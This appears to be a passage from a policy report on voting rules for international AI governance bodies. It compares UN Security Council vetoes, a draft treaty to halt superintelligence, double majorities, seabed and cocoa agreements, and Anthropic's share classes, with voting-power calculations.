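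Research from Tsinghua University gives this reading some support. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 AI agreements and institutions. They scored how much each one emphasises sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and WAICO's proposed design +2. They found no existing organisation that put development first and was open to every state regardless of its political values. The scores for WAICO are based on China's stated intentions as of June 2026, so they cannot show whether China will deliver.

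At that point Guey and colleagues could not say who would pay or who would decide, and they scored the plan one out of five on whether its institutions were in place. The signed agreement has since provided voting rules, a Secretariat and a method for sharing costs. The voting rules favour small members more than critics of a Chinese-led body might have expected.

One criticism of WAICO concerns what happens outside the Council. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues that institutions train officials, set standards and build networks, and so shape what countries regard as good practice. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he calls WAICO part of a Chinese strategy to set up parallel institutions and make state control of information seem normal. He describes Serbia's decision to join as a warning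 to Europe.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, is less sure that WAICO will set norms at all. She sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. In her view, it could give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and could also open markets for Chinese AI, which might spread Chinese standards along with the technology. She also thinks stricter testing through WAICO could make widely used models safer, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

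The two readings are compatible, because the favourable one best fits the Council's votes and the critical one best fits programmes that need no vote. China gave up little by accepting equal votes in a body that cannot restrict Chinese companies, just as Western governments had given up little in GATT. A small member may protect itself better by insisting that Chinese-funded programmes go through the Council. The agreement requires the Council to approve outside gifts, but it is less clear that a member's own projects need approval.

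As a supplier, China has less control than it might seem, because its companies release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, also writing for CEIAS, argues that this speeds up adoption but leaves the companies with little profit, and that they may struggle to finance their next models. A government that quarrelled with Beijing would lose its training places and perhaps its access to services hosted in China, but it could keep running the models it had already downloaded.

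## Vetoes for the leading powers

China could accept equal votes in WAICO without giving up much. But the leading powers would lose a great deal if other members could outvote them in an organisation able to halt a training run in California or Hangzhou. They would probably stay out, as the nuclear powers stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. One answer is a treaty that names the strongest states and gives each of them a veto. The UN's founders did this for questions of war and peace in 1945. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposed it for AI in a draft treaty of November 2025.

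### The bargain of 1945

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military force, and its decisions bind all UN members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects ten other members for two-year terms. Any non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. A permanent member can let a proposal it dislikes pass by abstaining.

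The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed on the veto at Yalta in February 1945, two months before fifty governments met in San Francisco to draft the UN Charter. *Living with the Veto* (Security Council Report, 2026) gives their reasons. The League of Nations Council had been gridlocked because any member could block action, and the League had also faltered without the United States. The great powers' own forces might have to carry out the new Council's decisions. In a joint statement, the conference's sponsors refused to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

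Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of states and that a fixed list of great powers would go out of date. H. V. Evatt of Australia proposed limiting the veto, but the conference rejected this by 20 votes to 10, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council*. Many delegates feared that the conference would fail if they limited the veto. Tom Connally, a US senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also report, "We tore up the Charter!", and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

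Forethought attributes the supermajority requirement to the insistence of smaller states. The original Council had 11 members and needed seven votes, so the five great powers had to win over two of the six elected members. Since the Council grew to 15 in 1965, they have needed four of the ten elected members. Seven elected members can therefore block a proposal by voting against it or abstaining.

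The Charter also requires a Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. The founders of an AI body might want a similar rule for votes on a member's own laboratories, but they would have to say who enforces it.

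The League is weaker evidence for vetoes than the founders suggested. Its unanimity rule would have given the United States a veto too, and the US Senate still rejected membership. Great powers also don't always insist on a veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the IAEA, where no member has one, but they have less need of it there because the agency's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

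### What the rule does to voting power

If abstentions count as votes against, a proposal passes when all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members support it. There are 848 ways to choose four or more members from ten, so there are 848 winning coalitions, and each permanent member is critical to all of them. An elected member is critical only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. The Banzhaf index is therefore:

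Permanent member: 848 / (5 × 848 + 10 × 84) = 848/5,080 = 16.7%

Elected member: 84/5,080 = 1.7%

The Shapley–Shubik index gives each permanent member 19.6% and each elected member 0.19%, a gap of about a hundred to one instead of ten to one. When members join in a random order, an elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members have already joined, which rarely happens. Both indices somewhat overstate the permanent members' control, because in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a proposal.

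On Coleman's measures, a permanent member scores 100% for preventing action and 2.7% for initiating it, while an elected member scores 9.9% and 0.3%. Elected members matter most when the great powers agree. If all five permanent members support a proposal and the other elected members vote at random, an elected member's vote decides the outcome about 16% of the time. A seat can also bring other benefits, such as more American aid.

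Enlarging the Council raised the elected members' combined share of the Banzhaf power from 9.5% to 16.5%, but each member's share is almost the same as the 1.6% it had under the 1945 rule.

Britain and France have the same formal power as the United States on the Council, but not in the IMF. A middle power negotiating over an AI body would therefore gain far more from a veto than from a slightly larger vote share.

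### The veto in practice

By 7 April 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 156 vetoes, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989.

Different members need a veto at different times. The Soviet Union cast many vetoes in the UN's first two decades, when most members leaned towards the West. The United States cast none until March 1970. By then decolonisation had changed the UN's membership, and the United States has since used the veto more than any other country. An American government that expects to win most votes in an AI body might still want a veto in case it later loses that support.

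Veto holders also protect their allies. The United States has most often used its veto on behalf of Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011. A government without a veto can therefore benefit from an ally's veto as long as the alliance lasts.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council cast 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. In 2024 they blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986. Vetoes fell to four in 2025, but the Council also adopted 44 resolutions, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). It had adopted 57 in 2021. Only 61.4% of the 2025 resolutions had unanimous support.

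Vetoes can fall without deadlock easing, because a government may drop a proposal that it expects a permanent member to veto. Myanmar's delegate complained that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on that country, according to the United Nations. The fall in resolutions and the decline in unanimity both suggest deadlock, although the Council may have passed fewer resolutions simply because it had less business.

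Other states have had little success in restraining the veto. About 130 have signed a code of conduct against blocking action on mass atrocities, but Britain and France are the only permanent members to have done so. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that it met on 1 October 2026 to discuss a veto over Iran. Unlike the Council, the Assembly cannot impose sanctions.

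The Charter also makes the veto almost impossible to remove, since an amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members. Britain and France therefore keep their vetoes however much their relative power declines, whereas the American veto at the IMF depends on the country's vote share. A treaty that named the United States and China as veto holders would similarly let them keep their vetoes even if other states overtook them in AI, unless the vetoes had an expiry date.

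### A council of two

The Institute's draft treaty goes further than the UN Charter, because only the two states with vetoes would have votes at the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, and think building it with present methods could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

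Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Article III sets up a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day, and an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would adopt the budget, appoint the technical body's Director-General and approve inspections of suspected sites. Both members would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

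In an emergency where waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft does not make clear whether the United States or China could cancel it sooner. The 30-day clause suggests that they could not. However, the general veto over the technical body has no exception for emergencies, and according to the commentary, rapid decisions must survive a veto by any Council member.

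An ordinary technical change would apparently stand unless a Council member vetoed it, but an emergency change would need both members' approval to continue. Either country could therefore end an emergency limit on its own developers by not approving it within a month.

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But they also expect that if both countries stopped without global enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. The plan therefore needs other governments' cooperation, which gives them more bargaining power before they sign than the voting rules would give them afterwards.

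The commentary says the Executive Council emulates the board of governors of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has no board of governors, so the comparison presumably refers to the IAEA's board, which has 35 members and no vetoes. The Cold War missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the commentary also cites, are a closer match.

Other states might get seats, but the draft leaves the choice of states to negotiation. The drafters expect that countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI may be included. Adding a member would need the consent of both the United States and China. Under Article III the new member would have its own veto, which would make agreement harder. If each member independently supported 80% of proposals, a council of two would adopt 64% of them and a council of five only 33%. The drafters want few parties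 to have a say in changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

Even a third Council member would have less power than the first two. For training runs that need approval, the draft requires written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it names those two countries instead of referring to Council members. A French or Indian member would need a further amendment to get its own inspectors.

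### What the other members could do

A state outside the Executive Council would have no voting power, and the United States and China would have 50% each. The draft still gives every party some formal rights.

| What any party may do | What stands in its way |
|---|---|
| Recommend an amendment | Both Council members must agree to adopt it |
| Take part in Council debates | It needs an invitation and has no vote |
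| Request an inspection of a suspected site | Both Council members must approve |
| Send a representative to the division that defines restricted research | Either Council member can veto the division's decisions |
| Act against a dangerous AI project, as a last resort by force | The Council reviews the action afterwards |
| Withdraw | It must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters |

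Countries would formally have an equal right to act against a dangerous project, but few could safely use it against the United States or China. The seat in the research division might be more useful, because the division's members would help decide which research to restrict. The draft does not specify their voting rules.

Amendments are a greater danger to the other members. They would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, and other parties would not have to ratify them. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of all members, including the Security Council's five permanent members. A state that signed the Institute's draft would apparently accept in advance whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed, including higher limits for themselves. If it left in protest, it would lose its chips and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack its facilities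 if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

In return, Scher and colleagues offer protection from a technology that they think could kill everyone, and continued access to AI. Parties could use existing models and buy chips from one another. These purchases would normally be approved, while requests from non-parties would normally be refused. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and the members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget. However, both the United States and China would have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment, so either could stop a Dutch company from selling a machine to Japan.

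A country with no frontier developers might reasonably accept this if it shared the fears behind the proposal. The limits would also bind American and Chinese companies, and the country would give up little training it had planned. A country with its own AI companies would give up more, because two foreign governments could each veto its medium-sized training runs and it could not veto theirs.

### When nothing passes

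A veto blocks a decision, so its effect depends on what happens if no decision is made. In October 2026 the Security Council had to decide the future of its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims. The United States proposed ending the mission in April 2027, and Russia proposed extending it until October 2027. Russia vetoed the American draft, and the Russian draft received only three of the nine votes it needed (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate therefore expired the next day, sooner than either country had proposed.

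Negotiators can get around a veto by choosing what happens if no resolution passes, as they did with sanctions on Iran. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, a party to the deal could complain that Iran had broken it. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Germany had no seat on the Council. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, because that required no vote.

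The panel of experts that monitored the sanctions had the opposite default, because its mandate would end unless the Council renewed it. Eleven members voted for renewal in September 2026, but Russia and China vetoed it (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The sanctions remained in force, but the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September. Russia argued that the Council no longer had any legal basis to discuss the matter (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

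The same choice arises for AI training. Suppose a council consists of the United States, China, Brazil, Kenya and Norway, and a motion needs three votes, including those of the United States and China. If training needs permission, members vote on whether to allow a run. If companies may train until the council bans it, members vote on whether to stop a run. The table shows the results when every member votes.

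| Whose training run | Members in favour of the run | If it needs permission | If it is legal until banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States only | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| American | All except China | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| American | United States and China | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| American | United States, China and Kenya | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Brazilian | All except the United States | Stopped | Goes ahead |
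| Brazilian | Brazil only | Stopped | Stopped |

The Banzhaf index is the same under both rules, at 41% each for the United States and China and 6% for each of the others, but the results are very different. If training is legal until banned, the United States can block a ban on an American company even when the other four members want one. Brazil can't do the same for a Brazilian company, because the United States and China can ban a Brazilian training run with the vote of either Kenya or Norway.

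If training needs permission, China can stop an American run by itself. Brazil, Kenya and Norway can also stop one together, even if both powers want it, because the United States and China have only two of the three votes needed. The Institute's council of two has no such safeguard. The Security Council is a precedent for adding one, since the great powers agreed in 1945 that they would need some elected members' votes.

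States without frontier developers are therefore better off if training needs permission, as long as they mainly want protection from other countries' AI. The rule is much less attractive to a state that hopes to build its own. If Brazil supports its own training run and the other four vote at random, the run goes ahead 25% of the time if it needs permission and 81% of the time if it is legal until banned. Permission would also need an expiry date, as with deployment in MacAskill's project.

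The default also determines whether a veto would persuade a leading power to join. If training is legal until banned, the United States risks little by joining, but the other members gain no control over American companies. If training needs permission, the United States can use its veto to stop Chinese runs but not to get its own approved, so it would give up a great deal by joining. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and expect it to appear only if leaders come to share their view of the danger.

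Their draft uses the cautious default for training but not for enforcement. Large training runs are illegal, and either power can veto a relaxation of the limit. But inspections also need both powers' consent, so the United States or China could refuse one at its own site. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to catch the other cheating, which leaves other members dependent on the rivalry between the two.

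The draft's inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. Any member can request an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so no country can block one alone. The procedure is largely untested, since no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Adopting it would still give states outside the Institute's Executive Council a way to have American and Chinese sites checked.

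## Requiring several groups to agree

Another approach to voting protects groups of states instead of giving vetoes to individual ones. Its supporters think that no single way of counting votes is fair. In their view, weighting votes by financial contribution lets rich members decide for everyone, while giving each state one vote lets members that pay very little decide how to spend what the others pay. So they think a proposal should need the consent of both the main contributors and the wider membership.

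A treaty can require several groups to agree through a double majority, in which a proposal must pass two counts, or through chambers that must each accept it. In MacAskill's project, the founders' consent is a double majority whose second count excludes everyone who joins later.

### Counting both money and members

Much of the argument for double majorities concerns the IMF. *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System* (Rapkin and Strand, 2006) proposes that a decision should require a majority of member states as well as a majority of weighted votes. Petróczy summarises the aim as balancing the equality of sovereign states with economic power. *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure* (Strand and Rapkin, 2012) simulates how the change would affect members' influence on the IMF's Executive Board.

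Campaigners also took up the idea. *Bridging the democratic deficit* (Chowla, Oatham and Wren, 2007) recommends it for any institution with weighted votes. The Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007) points out that legislatures often represent people in two ways, and argues that the IMF should do the same for its few rich members and its many poorer ones.

A double majority would have a large effect on the IMF's ordinary decisions. High-income countries hold about 70% of the votes, so they can pass most decisions alone. In a 2007 debate published by the Global Policy Forum, one contributor counted 30 IMF members in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 154 outside it. With a double majority, the 30 would have needed the support of at least 63 others. The poorer countries could not have passed anything alone either, because they lacked a majority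 of the weighted votes.

The same contributor preferred a double majority to splitting the IMF into creditors and debtors. One advantage is that nobody has to classify countries as creditors or debtors, which matters because their status can change. South Korea, for example, borrowed heavily from the IMF in 1997 and is now one of its creditors.

Dominique Strauss-Kahn tried to put double majorities on the reform agenda shortly before he became the IMF's head in 2007, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. The IMF has not adopted them for ordinary business, but it does use one for amendments to its founding agreement, which need three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes. Any 77 of the 191 members can therefore stop an amendment, however few votes they hold.

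Other institutions use double majorities more widely. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs support from at least 60% of the participating countries and from donors that have paid at least 60% of the contributions. No donor has paid more than 40%, so none can block a decision alone.

Nancy Birdsall of the Center for Global Development notes that three regional development banks elect their presidents by double majority. At the Inter-American Development Bank, a candidate needs a majority of the weighted votes and the support of most countries in the region. The largest shareholder can still get its candidate elected under this rule. In 2020 the United States, which has 30% of the votes, did so with the support of 23 of the 28 regional members.

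### An AI body with six members

Suppose an AI body has six members with 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the votes, and a proposal needs 60% to pass. The largest member needs another 10 points, which any one of the three middle-sized members can supply, as can the two smallest together. The largest member is critical to all 29 winning coalitions. The three middle-sized members are each critical to three, and the two smallest to one each. That makes 40 cases, so the largest member has 29/40 of the Banzhaf power, or 72.5%.

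If four of the six members must also vote yes, the largest member needs three partners. Any three bring at least 20 points, so the largest member and three others always have enough votes. The largest member is critical to all 16 winning coalitions, and each other member is critical to six. This gives the largest member 16/46 of the power, or 34.8%, and each other member 6/46, or 13.0%.

| Requirement | Largest member | 20% member | Each 10% member | Each 5% member | Winning coalitions, out of 64 |
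|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the votes | 72.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 29 |
| 60% of the votes and four members | 34.8% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 16 |
| 75% of the votes and four members | 33.3% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 14 |

The second count helps the smallest members most. The 20% member also gains, but it ends up level with members that have a quarter of its votes. If votes followed payments, a middle power in that position would have little reason to pay for the larger share. Raising the vote threshold to 75% fixes this, because the largest member's three partners must then hold 25% of the votes between them, which the 20% member can help to supply. The higher threshold also reduces the number of winning coalitions by two.

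The largest member keeps its veto under all three rules because the other five have only half the votes. But the second count reduces its power to initiate, which falls from 83% to 33% on Coleman's measure when four members must agree.

### The EU Council's rule

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, has a rule that would remove such a veto. Most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. To block a law on the population count, at least four states with more than 35% of the population must oppose it. Any 24 states can therefore pass a law, however few people live in them. Intelsat adopted a similar rule in 1973, when it let all but three of its governors overrule the other three.

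Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, but they cannot block a law without a fourth government. In November 2023 the three governments opposed including binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. In February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed a compromise that kept binding duties for these models, though lighter ones than the European Parliament had wanted. The three states influenced the text, but under the voting rule they could not have blocked it alone.

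No EU country has more than 35% of the EU's population, so none could block a decision alone even without the four-state requirement. The requirement only stops two or three large countries from blocking one together. In an AI body where the United States held half the votes, it would find a similar requirement much harder to accept, because it would lose a veto that it could otherwise use alone.

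The six-member body could add a rule that any five members can pass a proposal, however many votes they hold. The largest member's Banzhaf power would fall only from 34.8% to 30.0%, because the rule adds just one winning coalition, made up of the other five members. The index gives that coalition no special importance, although it could be the most important one to governments that want to restrain the largest member.

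### Equal blocks for exporters and importers

Commodity agreements divide their members into exporters and importers. Under UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026), the exporting countries together hold 1,000 votes and the importing countries hold another 1,000. Within each group, a country's votes depend mostly on how much cocoa it trades, with a minimum of five per country. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each group, and it binds all members.

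Exporters and importers therefore have equal votes as groups, but the votes are divided very unequally among the countries within each group. The agreement lists the votes as of October 2025.

| Exporters | Votes | Importers | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 400 | European Union | 947 |
| Ghana | 169 | Russia | 34 |
| Ecuador | 95 | Switzerland | 19 |
| Nigeria | 75 | | |
| Nineteen others | 261 | | |

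Côte d'Ivoire supplies about 46% of the world's cocoa exports. The agreement caps its votes at 400, which is still enough to block any decision. To pass one when every exporter votes, it needs another 267 votes. Ghana and Ecuador together have 264, so even Gabon, with five votes, could supply the last three. Ghana, Ecuador and Nigeria can also block a decision together.

On the importers' side, the cap does not apply to the EU, which votes as one member. It can pass or block anything there, however the other two members, Russia and Switzerland, vote. A vote requires a majority of the importing members to be present, so if the EU counts as one member, the other two's only leverage may be to prevent a vote by both staying away.

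The United States, the largest importer after the EU, is not a member. If it joined, its recent imports would give it about 160 of the importers' votes. The EU would still have roughly 790, more than two-thirds, so the United States would have no more power than Switzerland. An equal block of votes protects a small country only if no larger member dominates the block.

### The Seabed Authority's chambers

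The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. It divides states into more groups than the cocoa agreement does and gives each state one vote. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) sets out its current voting rules. These were meant to encourage every country to take part, but the United States has never joined.

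The Council of the International Seabed Authority has 36 members. Twelve of them sit in three chambers of four, and the developing countries among the other 24 form a fourth chamber. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, an important decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. The table uses the 2026 membership listed in the Authority's *The Council* and assumes that every member votes.

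| Group | Members in 2026 | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 3 |
| Large investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 3 |
| Developing countries | Brazil, Jamaica, Nigeria and 17 others | 11 |
| The whole Council | All 36 | 13 |

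Norway, Poland, Spain and Britain sit on the Council in 2026 but belong to no chamber. France, Germany and South Korea could together block a decision that the other 33 members supported. The developing countries gain much less from having a chamber, because they need 11 votes to block a decision through it and any 13 members can block one anyway.

The treaty requires only that no chamber has a majority against a proposal, so a chamber that splits two against two does not block it. This rule is slightly weaker than Forethought's description, in which all of the Council's groups have to vote in favour.

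If all 36 members voted independently, each member of the three small chambers would have about 3.3% of the Banzhaf power and every other member about 2.5%. The small-chamber members' real advantage is probably larger, because countries in the same chamber share an economic interest and are more likely to vote together.

A country may qualify for several groups but can represent only one of them, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026). China, for instance, represents the consumers, although it also has a large exploration programme. The Authority draws up new lists before each Council election, so a country's group can change as its economy does.

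### Chambers for AI

An AI body could have one chamber for countries that develop advanced AI, another for those that supply chips and chipmaking machines, and a third for those that mainly use AI. Suppose it has 24 members with one vote each. The developers are the United States, China and France, the suppliers are the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the other 18 are users. The body adopts the Seabed Authority's rule, so a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and no majority against it in any chamber.

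Any two developers or any two suppliers could block a proposal. The Netherlands would need one partner in its chamber to stop a rule on chip exports. Without chambers, it would need eight partners from the whole membership. The United States would need China or France to join it in blocking a proposal, so it would have no veto of its own.

The users would gain nothing from their chamber, because a majority in it would take ten votes and any nine members can already prevent a two-thirds majority. Their chamber would matter if the body required only a simple majority overall, because blocking a proposal without the chamber would then take 12 votes. Countries without AI laboratories should therefore look at the overall threshold before they use bargaining power to get a separate chamber.

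The wording of the voting rule matters a great deal in a small chamber. If the United States and China were the only members of a developers' chamber, and blocking a proposal required a majority against it, both would have to oppose it. If the treaty instead required a majority in favour, either could block the proposal alone.

The founders would also have to decide how to count votes within each chamber. If votes in the developers' chamber were proportional to computing power, the United States would hold about 75% of them and could decide for the whole chamber. China would then be in the same position as Switzerland in the cocoa agreement. China would presumably insist on equal votes or a chamber of its own.

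Defining the groups would cause further disputes. The United States develops AI, designs most of the leading chips and has many millions of users, so it could qualify for all three chambers. If it chose the suppliers' chamber, it could weaken the middle powers there and leave France and China to represent the developers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would object to giving it a seat, which could leave the suppliers' chamber without the most important supplier.

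### The risk of deadlock

The main objection to all these designs is that each additional group whose consent is required makes decisions easier to block. In the six-member example, the second count removes 13 of the 29 winning coalitions. In the Seabed Authority's Council, the chambers rule out about a quarter of the coalitions that could otherwise pass an important decision with a two-thirds majority.

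The Authority also seems to have deadlocked over its rules for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement to demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. The Council missed the deadline, and members were still divided in July 2026, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* (2026). Some wanted a pause until scientists know more about the risks, while others complained about the delay. The chambers are probably not the main cause, because the Council has negotiated these rules by consensus and its members disagree about whether mining should start at all.

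One reply to the objection is that a treaty can specify what happens when the groups fail to agree. The Authority has such a rule for individual mining plans. Once its expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally goes ahead after 60 days. Two of the four investors could therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that all 34 other members opposed. Under the agreement, if the Council misses the deadline for the mining rules, it is also to "consider and provisionally approve" a pending plan, though governments dispute whether this obliges them to approve it.

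Such a default prevents deadlock by favouring the companies that want to go ahead. If the 24-member AI body treated training runs in the same way, the United States and France could stop the other 22 members from blocking an American run. If training needed permission instead, the body would still deadlock at times, but this would hold up the developers and so give them a reason to compromise.

Members can also lower the thresholds, as they did in the cocoa agreement. Under the previous version, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2026), 75% of the members on each side, holding 85% of that side's votes, had to accept an amendment. The EU, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana could each block an amendment alone. The organisation expected a set of amendments from 2022 to take effect by October 2024, according to ConfectioneryNews' *International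 Cocoa Agreement amended to push for living income wage for farmers* (2022). The EU did not publish the amended text in its Official Journal until June 2026.

By then governments had drafted a new agreement, under which an amendment needs only half the members with half the votes on each side. Abidjan.net reported in *Le Conseil de l’organisation internationale du Cacao (ICCO) adopte l’entrée en vigueur* that the cocoa council had decided the agreement would take full effect on 1 October 2026. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana can no longer block an amendment alone, although the EU still can. Slow procedures within governments may explain much of the earlier delay, so the lower threshold may not make amendments much faster.

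The lower threshold also lets half of each side make the rest choose between accepting an amendment and leaving. A member that has not accepted an amendment when it takes effect must leave the agreement, unless the council gives it more time. In an AI body, this rule could drive out a chip supplier whose cooperation the others need.

A third reply is to require several groups to consent only where delay is safer than acting. A joint AI project could decide its budget by a single vote but require every chamber's consent before it deploys a new model.

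## Influence through shares, supply chains and separate coalitions

A state that expects to be outvoted in a global AI body can instead seek influence by buying shares in the companies that build AI, restricting exports that chipmakers need, or forming a coalition without the United States. Shares currently give foreign governments money but almost no control. Export restrictions and coalitions offer more influence, mainly by helping states bargain for better terms before a treaty is signed.

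### Owning part of the company

In Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, even rival states could buy shares in the private companies developing AGI, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of a company. The company's host government would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign investors to sell their shares. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries, which would make it harder for any one government to seize.

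Bostrom prefers international share ownership to a new international organisation because property rights are old and well tested. If pension funds and wealthy people in many countries owned the leading AI company, they would all lose money if a government seized it, and many would have the influence to resist. He also hopes that rival states with a share of the profits would race a little less hard, though he expects China to continue its own projects.

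Bostrom compares his model with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's present share ownership, which is slightly more equal. This is a reasonable comparison of who would profit. Bostrom also applies it to influence, which works only if votes follow ownership.

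### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, provided a practical test of this idea when it went public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the offering was open to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and some other European countries. Foreigners can also buy the shares on the American stock market.

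Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
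| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share decides nearly everything shareholders vote on, apart from the trust's seats on the board. It has 100% of the voting power on either index, as the United States would on ordinary decisions in MacAskill's project. Buyers of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a vote, according to the filing (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A government that had bought the entire offering could not have outvoted the founders. Buying 20% of the company, Bostrom's suggested limit, would have cost about $219 billion at the offer price, more than the $167 billion that eight allies would pay for 15% of MacAskill's project.

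Public shareholders matter in one case. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, it follows the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains. Seven people who all vote yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a departure. If one founder left and the other six voted at random, with yes and no equally likely, they would tie 31% of the time, though people who started a company together will usually agree more often than random voters.

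The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, but the trust's right to elect most of the board never expires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely in practice, and says they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

A foreign government that owned shares in Anthropic could also sue its directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct along with its profits. Under Delaware law, an investor with $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind can sue if the directors fail to do so. That is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, a trivial sum for a government. But the same law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, so the suit would be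 hard to win.

### What ownership leaves to the host government

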